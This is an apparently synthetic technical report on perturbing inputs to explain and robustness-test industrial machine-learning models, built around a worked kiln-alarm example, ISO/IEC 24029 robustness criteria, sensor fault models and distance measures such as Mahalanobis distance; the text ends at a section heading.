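# Perturbing inputs and examining nearby cases to explain and test industrial machine-learning models

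## What changing an input can reveal about a model

Perturbing a model means deliberately changing its input to see how the output responds. Engineers do this to machine-learning models to learn which inputs a particular prediction depends on and whether the prediction would hold despite sensor noise, drift, a broken instrument or tampering. They only need to be able to give the model inputs and read its outputs, which helps when a plant's model came from a supplier as software they can't inspect.

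A trained model can be treated here as a function. *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) writes a deep neural network as $f: X \to Y$, a mapping from a space of inputs to a space of outputs. The description also fits a decision tree or a hand-written formula. Training sets the numbers inside $f$, and after that only the input $x$ varies. The input may be a row of sensor readings, an image, or a time series (readings from successive moments).

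Four industrial uses recur in this report. A *soft sensor* is a model that uses readings the plant already has to estimate a quantity that is too slow or costly to measure directly. For example, *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) examines a network that estimates the charge left in a battery from five input features. *Fault classification* assigns a label to readings, such as "healthy", "worn bearing" or "imbalance" for a vibration spectrum.

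*Remaining-life prediction* estimates how long a component will last, usually from a window of readings by several sensors. In April 2023, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace reported on such a model for mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance crews use its output on the ground. The last use is *visual inspection*, where the input is a photograph of a part. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists vision-based maintenance inspection as one of three aeronautical cases for a research project on approving machine-learning systems.

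Soft sensors and remaining-life models output a number, while fault classifiers and most inspection models output a label. The acceptable response to a perturbation depends on the type of output.

### One change, two questions

Take an input $x$, change it a little to $x'$, and compare $f(x')$ with $f(x)$. If the output moves, then at this input it depends on whatever changed. Perturbation-based explanation is largely the business of collecting such facts. In the basic recipe that Ivanovs and colleagues describe, one compares the output with some element of the input present and then absent, and counts the element as important if its removal changes the output considerably. (LIME and Shapley values, two well-known methods, boil many comparisons down to one number per input.)

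The same comparison becomes a test once someone has decided what the model's output should be. Ivanovs and colleagues recount the case of a classifier that was unusually good at recognising horses in a public collection of photographs. It had learned to rely on a copyright tag that appeared on some of the horse pictures. Removing the tag made it misclassify the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made it label the car a horse. Removing the tag explains the prediction by showing what it depended on. It is also a robustness test that the classifier fails, because the correct label is the same with or without the tag. An inspection system could go wrong in the same way if the factory photographed its rejected parts on a different bench from the good ones.

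Unlike an explanation, a test requires a prior decision about how far the output may move. The draft third part of the international standard on neural-network robustness, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), presents two options: the output should stay unchanged under the perturbation, or it may change within a given limit. Somebody who knows the process has to choose between them, because the perturbation itself doesn't determine which is right.

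Research on adversarial attacks (inputs altered to force a wrong answer) and research on explanation have mostly developed separately. Ivanovs and colleagues observe that researchers usually present the two as separate or even contrasting fields, though they also cite a study that used adversarial inputs to explain recurrent networks. The separation seems to come more from habit than from a difference in method.

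The engineer can also take $x'$ from the plant's own records instead of constructing it. The records may contain an hour much like the one in question, and the engineer can compare the model's outputs for the two. A recorded case is useful because the plant actually produced those readings. However, it usually differs from $x$ in more than one reading, which makes it harder to tell which difference changed the output.

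### An invented kiln alarm

The alarm below is invented. No kiln runs it, and its coefficients have no merit beyond easy arithmetic. Its value is that anyone can work out by hand what it does, and so compare one method's answer with another's. The alarm computes a score

$$s = 0.04\,(T_1 - 200) + 0.02\,(F - 50) + 0.10\,\max(0,\ |T_1 - T_2| - 6)$$

and sounds when $s$ is 1 or more. $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the readings, in °C, of two thermocouples on the same kiln, and $F$ is the reading of a flow meter.

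The first term adds 0.04 to the score for each degree that $T_1$ reads above 200 and subtracts 0.04 for each degree below. The second term does the same for flow, at 0.02 per unit above or below 50. The third term depends on the gap between the two thermocouples, which sit on the same kiln and should read about the same. A gap of up to 6 °C adds nothing, and each further degree adds 0.10, whichever thermocouple reads higher. $T_1$ therefore affects the score through the first and third terms, and $T_2$ only through the third.

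| Reading | Value in the case examined | Process standard deviation | Sensor-noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_1$ (°C) | 210 | 10 | 2 |
| $T_2$ (°C) | 210 | 10 | 2 |
| $F$ | 60 | 5 | 0.5 |

The process standard deviation measures how much a reading varies during normal kiln operation, and the sensor-noise standard deviation measures how much it varies when conditions in the kiln are steady. A 5 °C change in $T_1$ is therefore ordinary for the process but rather large for sensor noise.

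In the case examined, the three terms contribute 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the score is 0.6 and the alarm is silent. Whether $T_2$ appears to affect this result depends on how much it is changed. Lowering $T_2$ by 5 °C leaves the score the same, which would suggest that $T_2$ is irrelevant. Lowering it by 10 °C makes the gap between the thermocouples exceed the allowance by 4 °C, which raises the score to 1.0 and sets off the alarm.

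### Local robustness

A *neighbourhood* of an input is the set of inputs that count as close to it under some stated distance. A model is *locally robust* at $x$ if its output stays acceptable for every input in a stated neighbourhood of $x$. For a classifier, acceptable means the same label:

$$\text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in the neighbourhood of } x.$$

For a regressor, a model whose output is a number, asking for exactly the same output would be hopeless, since almost any change of input shifts the number slightly. The usual condition is a tolerance $\epsilon$:

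$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in the neighbourhood of } x.$$

*Hierarchical Testing with Rabbit Optimization for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests remaining-life prediction for fuel cells and uses this condition with a disturbance of size at most $r$. The paper states the condition for all inputs $x$; fixing a single $x$ gives the local version. *Analytical Verification of Performance of Deep Neural Network Based Time-Synchronized Distribution System* (2023) applies the same idea to a network that estimates the electrical state of a power grid, and calls the network robust if its output deviation is guaranteed to stay within an acceptable threshold.

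The kiln alarm is both sorts of model at once, since $s$ is a number and the alarm is a label, and the two conditions can disagree about it. Let each reading in the examined case vary by up to two sensor-noise standard deviations, so 4 °C for each thermocouple and 1 unit for the flow. The worst combination is $T_1 = 214$, $T_2 = 206$, $F = 61$, which gives

$$s = 0.56 + 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.98.$$

The alarm stays silent throughout this neighbourhood, though only just, so the decision is locally robust. If an operator watches the score itself and needs it to stay within 0.1, the score is not locally robust, because it moves by 0.38. If the neighbourhood is halved to one noise standard deviation, the score moves by at most 0.09, so both the decision and the score are locally robust. Robustness here depends on the neighbourhood and the tolerance, which a bare claim that a model "is robust" leaves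 out.

The tolerance can be asymmetric. Hu and colleagues point out that underestimating remaining life leads to unnecessary maintenance, while overestimating it may end in a catastrophic failure. An engineer who accounts for this will allow a smaller increase in the estimate than decrease. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) permits this by requiring the output to stay between separately specified lower and upper bounds for inputs within 5% of $x$.

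Sometimes the tolerance should apply to a consequence of the output rather than to the output itself. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark in which a network predicts operating settings for a power grid. The proposers perturb the electrical load and check whether the predicted settings break physical limits, such as the maximum power flow on a line, by more than an acceptable amount. The aim is to avoid overloading the lines, and a setting may change considerably without causing an overload.

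The definition compares the model only with itself, so a model that is wrong at $x$ can be wrong throughout the neighbourhood and still satisfy the condition. It is therefore sensible to begin from an input where the model is right. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) does this in its example of a correctly classified car that should still be classified as a car when the picture is rotated by up to 5 degrees. The standard also warns that a local guarantee covers only the sample in question.

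### When the output ought to move

A useful model must respond to some changes in its inputs as well as being robust to others. An alarm with its wires cut is perfectly robust, because its output never changes whatever the sensors do, but it can't warn anyone. ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines *stability* as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and *sensitivity* as the extent to which it varies.

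The notes to the definitions of stability and sensitivity distinguish the two by the kind of input change, whereas the definitions alone make them opposite ends of one scale. The distinction is clearest in the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, which describes stability as "not responding to change when input change is noise" and sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative". A good model has both. The published 2023 version keeps the sense of the first note, but its second note describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when the input changes are informative. This reverses the draft and contradicts the definition it accompanies, so it is almost certainly a mistake.

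The meaning of "sensitivity" also shifts between parts of the standard. The 2025 draft of Part 3 uses it for the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood when the inputs vary. A supplier who reports good sensitivity could therefore mean that the model responds when it should, or that it doesn't respond too much, so it is worth asking which.

Remaining-life prediction shows why one model has to meet both demands. In a benchmark that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition, Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional networks that estimate remaining life from sensor time series. Some checks test local robustness by varying between 2 and 16 inputs by 5% to 40%. Others test monotonicity, which requires the output to move in only one direction as an input shifts steadily in one direction. For example, remaining life shouldn't lengthen as a wear indicator climbs. The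 monotonicity checks use shifts of 5% to 20%, so a 10% change could appear in either kind of check.

Monotonicity constrains the direction of a model's response but not its size. A network that always outputs the same number would pass the robustness checks, and would also pass the monotonicity checks if they allow a flat response. The benchmark's third kind of property would be harder for such a network to satisfy, because it requires the predicted life to fall within an expected range when the inputs are within certain ranges. If two of those expected ranges do not overlap, a constant output cannot satisfy both.

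All this assumes that somebody can tell noise from information, which may not be possible from the numbers alone. In the earlier example, the kiln alarm was silent with a score of 0.6. If the kiln then heats up by 10 °C, both thermocouples read 220, the score becomes 1.0, and the alarm sounds. Here the change is informative, and the alarm sounds correctly.

Now suppose the kiln's temperature has not changed. A thermocouple measures temperature relative to a reference junction, so if the two instruments share a junction, an error there can add 10 °C to both readings. The model then receives the same input as before, 220, 220 and 60, and the score again rises from 0.6 to 1.0, but this time the alarm is false. Because the input is the same in both cases, no function of these three readings could raise the alarm in the first case but not the second.

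In a third case, the second thermocouple develops a fault and reads 200 while everything else stays the same. The score is again 1.0, this time because of the disagreement term. Whether this is a failure depends on what the alarm is for. The alarm is wrong if it means "the kiln is too hot", but right if it means "go and look at the kiln or its instruments". ISO/IEC states that a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output. For the kiln, this means specifying what physical event a perturbation represents before judging whether the response is right.

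## Choosing perturbations and measuring their strength

Before running a robustness test, an engineer should write down the changes the model must withstand, the response expected to each, and the result that will count as a pass. An engineer who sets these after seeing the results can usually find a perturbation size at which the model passes.

For the invented kiln alarm, starting from readings of 210, 210 and 60, part of a specification could look like this:

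| Change | Severity | Expected response | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on all three readings | One sensor-noise standard deviation | Silence | Alarm sounds in at most 1 of 10,000 trials |
| $T_1$ reads consistently high or low | Up to 4 °C | Silence | Silence at every size tested |
| $T_2$ goes missing | One reading | Silence | Silence in every trial |
| The kiln heats up | Both thermocouples rise by 10 °C or more | Alarm | Alarm in every trial |

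The kiln heating up is no fault at all. It is in the table because an alarm that never sounds would otherwise pass.

The threshold for noise depends on how people will use the alarm. Suppose the alarm computes its score once a minute, or 1,440 times a day, with fresh noise each time. A failure rate of 1 in 100 would mean about 14 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore them. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one a week.

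### What the draft standard requires

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), the draft third part of the standard on neural-network robustness, places the choice of perturbations at "inception", the stage at which a project sets a system's objectives. The developer starts from the *operating domain*, the range of input conditions in which the system is meant to work, and specifies the perturbations that the system should withstand there. The draft recommends ("should") a formal description of each type of perturbation, its variability and its intensity, but it requires ("shall") thresholds, which the developer has to justify in the documentation.

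A developer who sets no threshold at inception must set one during design, based on the model's measured baseline performance. This is a little weaker because by then the developer knows how well the model performs in ordinary conditions, but they still set the threshold before the perturbation tests.

The draft describes two ways to list perturbations. The top-down method starts with the operating domain and breaks it into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car. The bottom-up method starts with field data, including records of failures, and uses them to find kinds of perturbation that nobody had listed. For a kiln, top-down analysis would readily identify thermocouple noise and a blocked flow meter. Engineers might need a maintenance log to think of a thermocouple rewired with its leads reversed, so that its reading falls as the kiln heats up.

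ISO recommends the top-down route at inception and treats later adjustments, during development, as typical of the bottom-up route. The draft also links each route to particular test methods, but the methods seem only loosely matched to the routes. For instance, it assigns curvature analysis to the bottom-up route, but that method measures how sharply the surface formed by a network's outputs bends, which doesn't require a record of field failures.

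The form of the threshold depends on the test. A performance-drop test compares performance on ordinary data with performance under unusual conditions, and the system passes if the drop is below the threshold. A targeted test applies one well-understood change and measures the percentage of cases with the wrong response. For tests that estimate how often random perturbations cause a violation, the threshold is a critical probability. For curvature analysis and methods based on how well the data separate into classes, the draft advises using the results only to compare models.

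A drop in accuracy can understate how many predictions a perturbation changes. Suppose a fault classifier labels 950 of 1,000 vibration spectra correctly. If noise then makes 20 of the correct labels wrong and 20 of the wrong ones correct, accuracy does not drop even though 40 labels have changed.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) count how often perturbed measurements change the actions that an AI agent recommends to power-grid operators. At each step, they compare the agent's action with and without the perturbation. They also score how similar the two actions are, so that a different setting at the same substation counts as a smaller change than an action elsewhere in the grid. However, a count of changed decisions penalises the agent even for switching from a bad action to a good one, so both the count and the drop in performance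 are worth reporting.

The draft requires testers to assess each perturbation separately wherever possible, and then meaningful combinations. For the kiln, testing one stuck thermocouple at a time would miss what happens when both stick. If only $T_1$ sticks at 210 while the kiln heats up by 10 °C, $T_2$ reads 220, the gap between them brings the score to 1.0, and the alarm sounds. If both thermocouples stick, perhaps because a shared data logger has frozen, the score stays at 0.6 however hot the kiln gets.

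Testers must also evaluate each part of the operating domain against its own threshold. Once the system is in use, its operators must regularly collect representative data and reapply the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. Moving to different hardware can change a network's arithmetic, so the draft recommends checking for that too.

As far as the record shows, ISO's 24029-3 is not yet a published standard. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it as under development, with the members' vote on the draft closed. The catalogue of Serbia's national standards institute dates that stage to 28 April 2026. The text may still change, so a supplier who claims to follow 24029-3 should say which draft they mean.

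The EU's AI Act has its own robustness duty. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under its Annex I. Machinery is due to get equivalent rules under a separate regulation by 2 August 2028.

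### Common sensor perturbations

Let $x_t$ be a sensor's reading at time step $t$, $x'_t$ the perturbed reading, and $\tau_t$ the time stamped on it. Six perturbations cover most of what goes wrong with industrial sensors:

| Perturbation | Formula | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | $x'_t = x_t + n_t$, with $n_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | Standard deviation $\sigma$ |
| Bias | $x'_t = x_t + b$ | Offset $b$ |
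| Drift | $x'_t = x_t + r\,(t - t_0)$ for $t \ge t_0$ | Rate $r$ and time since $t_0$ |
| Stuck value | $x'_t = x_{t_0}$ for $t_0 \le t < t_0 + d$ | Duration $d$ |
| Dropout | $x'_t = m_t x_t$, with $m_t = 0$ with probability $p$, otherwise 1 | Probability $p$ |
| Timing error | $\tau'_t = \tau_t + e_t$, with $e_t \sim N(0, \sigma_\tau^2)$ | Standard deviation $\sigma_\tau$, in seconds |

Here $N(0, \sigma^2)$ is the normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The shape of the noise matters as well as its standard deviation. Uniform noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C never moves a reading by more than 3.5 °C, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation moves about 5% of readings by more than 4 °C. The draft standard gives the example of testing an image model with Gaussian and uniform noise separately.

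Some severities can only be judged with knowledge of the plant. A thermocouple that drifts by 0.1 °C a day is 3 °C out after a month and 9 °C out after three, so the engineer has to know how often it is recalibrated. A stuck sensor causes no error while conditions are steady, but its error grows as the process moves away from the frozen value. A 30-second timing error is harmless in a kiln at a steady temperature but amounts to 1 °C in one heating at 2 °C a minute.

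Sensors also get noisier as the equipment around them wears out. For tests of remaining-life prediction, Zhuang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Constrained Mamba-SDE for Remaining Useful Life Prediction under Irregular Observations*, use a noise variance of

$$\sigma_{\text{base}}^2\,\bigl(1 + \alpha\,(1 - \mathrm{HI}_t)\bigr),$$

where $\mathrm{HI}_t$ is a health index that falls as the machine degrades and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the noise responds. With $\alpha = 3$, the variance quadruples, and the standard deviation doubles, as the index goes from 1 to 0. The noise is then worst near the end of the machine's life, when an accurate prediction matters most.

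The same scheme separates two kinds of data loss. In one, each sensor drops readings independently with probability $p$, as when a wireless network loses packets. In the other, every sensor stops providing readings for a period. Zhuang and colleagues draw the number of these gaps from a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) and their lengths from a normal distribution. An implementation has to truncate the lengths, since a normal distribution can produce negative values.

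The fraction of missing data is the same whether ten readings in a hundred are lost at scattered points or in a single burst. Scattered losses leave most gaps one reading wide, and a model can fill them from the neighbouring values, whereas a burst may hide the whole event of interest.

For timing errors, Zhuang and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the timestamps and then enforce a minimum gap between successive ones, because a large enough error would otherwise put two readings in the wrong order. A logger that stamps every reading 30 seconds late should instead be modeled as a constant delay, $x'_t = x_{t-k}$, where $k$ is the severity.

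The most awkward choice in testing dropout is what to give the model in place of the lost reading. The formula in the table uses zero. In the kiln example, a zero for $T_2$ makes the gap between the thermocouples 210 °C and raises the score from 0.6 to 21.0. Repeating the last value of $T_2$ leaves the score at 0.6. Whether the alarm meets the specification's requirement for a missing $T_2$ therefore depends on how the data-collection software replaces missing readings, and the tester needs to reproduce that behaviour. The model that Zhuang and colleagues propose also takes a mask, a row of ones and zeros marking which readings are present, so it can distinguish a missing reading from a reading of zero.

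Real faults also last for a while. In one of the tests by Tjhay and colleagues, each new fault affects one measurement on the grid. With probability 0.2 the value becomes zero, which represents a complete failure to measure. Otherwise a random factor multiplies it. The fault lasts six steps on average, or half an hour at five minutes per step. Its duration follows a geometric distribution, so the fault is equally likely to end at the next step however long it has already lasted. This suits an intermittent communication link better than a broken thermocouple, which stays broken until somebody replaces it.

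### Adding several changes into one number

Once a perturbation touches more than one input, the tester needs a rule for its overall size. Write $\delta_i = x'_i - x_i$ for the change in input $i$. The four usual measures are

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of inputs with } \delta_i \ne 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|,$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

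The count of changed inputs, $\|\delta\|_0$, suits instrument faults because a broken sensor can give almost any reading, but usually few sensors break at once. It isn't strictly a norm, since doubling every change leaves it the same. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so one change of 6 counts the same as three changes of 2. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance. It fits independent Gaussian noise of equal spread, because any two noise vectors with the same L2 norm are equally likely. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, and it fits tolerances that a manufacturer states for each instrument separately.

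None of the last three makes sense for raw readings in different units. A change of 5 °C in $T_1$ and 1 unit in $F$ has an L2 size of 5.1, but that number has no meaningful unit. If the plant measured flow in a unit a thousand times smaller, the same flow change would become 1,000 and the temperature change would barely affect the result.

The solution is to divide each change by a scale for that input before taking the norm. The choice of scale determines what the result measures. Dividing by the process standard deviation shows how large the change is relative to the plant's normal variation, and gives 0.5 for the thermocouple and 0.2 for the flow. Dividing the same changes by the sensor-noise standard deviation gives 2.5 and 2, and shows whether they could be mistaken for measurement error.

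A third option is to scale the change by the instrument's range. On a thermocouple with a range of 0 to 1,000 °C, a 5 °C change is 0.5% of range. If the plant replaces it with one that covers 0 to 500 °C, the same change becomes 1%, even though the kiln and the alarm are the same. Range scaling is convenient when nobody has good records of the process, but the result depends partly on which instrument the plant bought.

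When the perturbations represent deliberate manipulation, their size can also be limited to what a defender would fail to notice. Tjhay and colleagues cap such changes at 10% of each reading because an earlier study stated that the grid's own error-checking calculation cannot detect changes up to that size.

Even with the same scale, the norm changes how much a result covers. The earlier check of the kiln alarm let each reading vary by up to two noise standard deviations, which is an L-infinity neighbourhood of radius 2. Its worst corner, with $T_1$ up by 4, $T_2$ down by 4 and flow up by 1, has an L2 size of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.5$ noise standard deviations, so an L2 neighbourhood of radius 2 excludes it. With three inputs, that L2 neighbourhood has about half the volume of the L-infinity one, so two suppliers could both claim robustness "up to strength 2" when one had checked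 only about half as much of the input space as the other.

The difference between the L2 and L-infinity sizes grows with the number of inputs. If every reading in a window of 100 changes by one noise standard deviation, the L-infinity size is 1 and the L2 size is 10. An L2 limit that suits a three-input alarm would therefore be far too strict for a remaining-life model that takes a long window of readings as input.

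### Percentages and the position of zero

Testers often state a perturbation as a percentage, and the percentage may be of the reading itself. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, add Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of each reading:

$$\sigma_j = \varepsilon\,|x_j|.$$

They use business data on customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover, where this is often reasonable. For example, an income of zero means no income, and a rounding error of a few percent grows with the amount.

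Temperature in degrees Celsius has no such zero. It starts from the freezing point of water, which has nothing to do with how a thermocouple fails. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the noise on $T_1$ depends on the scale in which somebody stored the reading:

| Scale | $T_1$ on that scale | 5% noise, converted to °C |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 210 | 10.5 |
| Fahrenheit | 410 | 11.4 |
| Kelvin | 483 | 24.2 |
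| Standard deviations from an average of 200 °C | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The last line of the table needs care because many pipelines standardise the data (subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation) before it reaches the model. If the tester applies proportional noise after that step, readings near the average get almost no noise and those far from it get the most.

Flow is different, since zero flow means that nothing is moving, and proportional noise is a fair description of some flow meters over part of their range. Near zero it breaks down, because a real meter still flickers when the pipe is empty. Văduva and colleagues handle a reading of exactly zero by setting $\sigma_j = \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a flow of 0.01 then gets noise of 0.0005 and a flow of 0 gets noise of 0.05, a hundred times as much. A smoother rule combines a constant part with a proportional part:

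$$\sigma^2 = a^2 + (\varepsilon x)^2.$$

For the kiln's flow meter, $a = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$ give a standard deviation of 0.5 at a flow of 60, which matches the meter's assumed noise, and 0.4 at zero flow.

The random factor that Tjhay and colleagues apply to grid measurements also leaves zeros unchanged, so a power line that carries nothing will always read zero. They draw the factor from a log-normal distribution, which produces only positive numbers, so the noise can never reverse the apparent direction of a small flow. Testing either case requires an additive error.

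*Signal-to-noise ratio* raises the question again. Engineers usually state it in decibels:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{signal power}}{\text{noise power}}.$$

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a weaker perturbation. For a vibration signal that swings around zero, signal power is the average of the squared values. For a thermocouple that reads about 210 °C with a process standard deviation of 10 °C, power can be defined in at least two ways. If it is the variance around the average, noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C gives a ratio of about 100 to 4, or 14 decibels. If it is the average squared reading, the same noise gives 40 decibels in Celsius and 48 in kelvin. Subtracting the average first makes the ratio independent of where the temperature scale places zero, and a test report should state whether the tester did so.

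### Categories and hard limits

Some inputs have no intermediate values. A valve may be open or closed, and a kiln may fire one of several product grades. If the software codes three grades as 1, 2 and 3, Gaussian noise can produce a value such as 1.3, which matches no grade, and under the norms, grade 3 will be further from grade 1 than grade 2 is.

It is better to perturb a category by replacing it with another that could occur in its place, and the specification should list the allowed replacements. For example, an operator may well select the neighbouring grade on a menu by mistake, but a valve would report "closed" while the flow meter reads 60 only if one of the two instruments were faulty. The strength of the perturbation is the number of replacements, which the tester can report separately from the strength of the numerical changes.

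Sometimes a method needs a single number to measure changes in both categorical and numerical inputs. Gower's distance, a common choice, scores each category 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't, scores each numerical input by its change as a fraction of its range, and averages the scores. Replacing one grade with another therefore counts as much as moving a thermocouple reading across its entire range, even though nobody chose to make those changes equivalent.

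Numerical inputs have limits of their own. A valve can't be more than 100% open, and a flow meter that measures in one direction may have no way to report a negative flow. The usual treatment is *clipping*, which moves any value beyond a limit back to that limit:

$$x' = \min\bigl(u,\ \max(l,\ x + \delta)\bigr),$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits. Clipping alters the perturbation, and the effect can be large near a limit. Take a flow of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 27% of the draws fall below zero, and moving them up to zero raises the average reading from 0.30 to 0.38. The tester meant to add noise but has also added a bias. Redrawing every negative value until a positive one appears is worse here, since it raises the average to 0.53. Whichever method the tester uses, the strength to report is that of the change the model actually received.

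The tester also needs separate limits for the physical quantity and the instrument's reading. A kiln's flow can't fall below zero if a non-return valve blocks it, but a badly zeroed meter may report −0.2. The simplest way to apply both limits is to follow the order in which events happen. The tester first changes the physical quantity and keeps it within physical limits, then adds the instrument's error and keeps the result within the range that the instrument can report. Limits on single inputs are not enough, because a combination of readings can be impossible even when each reading is allowed.

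### Distances between time series

For a model that reads a window of measurements, a small delay can look like a large perturbation. Suppose a thermocouple records 210, 210, 220, 210, 210, and a late timestamp shifts the peak by one step, giving 210, 210, 210, 220, 210. The L1 distance between the two series is 20 °C and the L2 distance is 14.1 °C, the same as if two readings had each been wrong by 10 °C. The effect is more extreme for vibration signals, where a shift of half a cycle turns a steady oscillation into its own negative even though the bearing hasn't changed.

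The simplest remedy tries a range of shifts and keeps the smallest distance. *Dynamic time warping* is more flexible and allows the delay to vary along the series. It matches each reading in series $a$ with one or more readings in series $b$, without ever going back in time, and finds the matching with the lowest total difference. If $D(i,j)$ is the lowest cost of matching the first $i$ readings of $a$ with the first $j$ of $b$, then

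$$D(i,j) = |a_i - b_j| + \min\bigl\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\bigr\}.$$

The distance for the shifted peak is zero because the two peaks match and the remaining readings are all 210. If the peak stays in place but reaches 222 instead of 220, the distance is 2 °C.

A distance of zero is correct when timing doesn't matter. It would be dangerous for an alarm that has to sound within a minute, because a five-minute delay would also count as no perturbation. Testers can limit how far apart in time two matched readings may be, and can report the shift in seconds alongside the difference that remains after alignment.

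### Two changes that just trigger the kiln alarm

All the measures so far treat the inputs as if they varied separately. The kiln's thermocouple readings tend to vary together because they come from the same kiln, and taking this into account can change which of two perturbations counts as stronger.

Start again from 210, 210 and 60, where the score is 0.6. In a *common rise*, both thermocouples go up by 10 °C. In a *split*, they move apart by 4.17 °C each, so that $T_1$ reads 214.17 and $T_2$ reads 205.83, a gap of 8.33 °C. Each change brings the score to the alarm's limit:

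$$\text{common rise: } s = 0.80 + 0.20 + 0 = 1.00,$$

$$\text{split: } s = 0.567 + 0.200 + 0.233 = 1.00.$$

The common rise has a Euclidean size of 14.1 °C, more than twice the split's 5.9 °C. Yet anyone who worked with the kiln would find the split stranger, because the kiln's temperature often moves by 10 °C and changes both readings, while two instruments on the same kiln seldom disagree by 8 °C.

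*Mahalanobis distance* puts a number on that intuition. It measures a change against the way the inputs usually vary together:

$$D_M = \sqrt{\delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. This holds each input's variance (its squared standard deviation) on the diagonal, and elsewhere the covariance of each pair, which is large when the two tend to rise and fall together. For the thermocouples,

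$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 96 \\ 96 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each 100 is the square of the process standard deviation, 10 °C. The 96 follows if each thermocouple's noise is independent of the other's and of the kiln's temperature. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C then contributes 4 to each reading's variance, and the remaining 96 comes from the kiln's real temperature, which both thermocouples measure.

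With two inputs of equal variance $v$ and covariance $c$, the squared distance separates into a part for moving together and a part for moving apart:

$$D_M^2 = \frac{(\delta_1 + \delta_2)^2}{2(v + c)} + \frac{(\delta_1 - \delta_2)^2}{2(v - c)}.$$

The common rise has only the first part, $20^2/392 = 1.02$, which gives a distance of about 1.0. The split has only the second, $8.33^2/8 = 8.68$, which gives about 2.9. (The flow doesn't change, so it drops out provided that it varies independently of the temperatures.)

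| Measure | Common rise | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs changed | 2 | 2 |
| L1 (°C) | 20 | 8.3 |
| L2 (°C) | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| L-infinity (°C) | 10 | 4.2 |
| L-infinity in process standard deviations | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity in sensor-noise standard deviations | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The common rise is at least as strong as the split under every norm, but the split is almost three times as strong by Mahalanobis distance. If the two readings jointly follow a normal distribution, their Mahalanobis distance from the average exceeds $d$ with probability $e^{-d^2/2}$. That probability is about 60% for the common rise, at a distance of 1.0, and a little over 1% for the split, at 2.9.

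The reversal depends on which variation goes into $\Sigma$. The matrix above describes how the plant behaves, so the tester can use it to judge how ordinary a change would be in operation. To judge how plausible the change is as measurement error, the tester would use the noise alone, with variances of 4 and no covariance. The distances then become 7.1 for the common rise and 2.9 for the split. The common rise is again the larger perturbation, because independent noise will hardly ever push both thermocouples up by 10 °C at once.

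Mahalanobis distance also depends on a covariance estimate that is easy to get wrong. If the covariance were 90 instead of 96, the split would have a distance of 1.9, and if it were 98, the distance would be 4.2. The common rise would stay at about 1.0 in both cases. The split's distance is sensitive because it depends on the variance of the gap between the thermocouples, which is small. A few weeks of records with a faulty instrument in them would inflate that variance, and the same fault would then look normal. It makes sense to remove known faults from the records before estimating $\Sigma$, and to check how much the distances change when the estimate changes.

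None of these measures can determine whether the alarm should sound. The instruments would show the same common rise if the kiln really were 10 °C hotter, and the specification requires an alarm in that case. A tester might consider the perturbation weak because its Mahalanobis distance is only 1.0, expect no alarm, and wrongly record a failure when the alarm sounds.

The engineer might still want the specification to require no alarm when a fault in a shared reference junction adds 10 °C to both readings. That fault gives the model the same input as a real rise, so this requirement would contradict the one that calls for an alarm when the temperature really rises. The plant would have to add another measurement, such as the junction's temperature, or accept a false alarm when the junction fails.

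## Measuring which inputs move the output

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much each input moves a model's output. A *local* analysis starts from one set of readings, such as the kiln's 210, 210 and 60, and varies the inputs around it. A *global* analysis varies the inputs over their whole range. Local methods need far fewer runs of the model, but on the kiln alarm, the local method that needs the fewest runs fails to detect any effect from the second thermocouple.

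### Derivatives and finite differences

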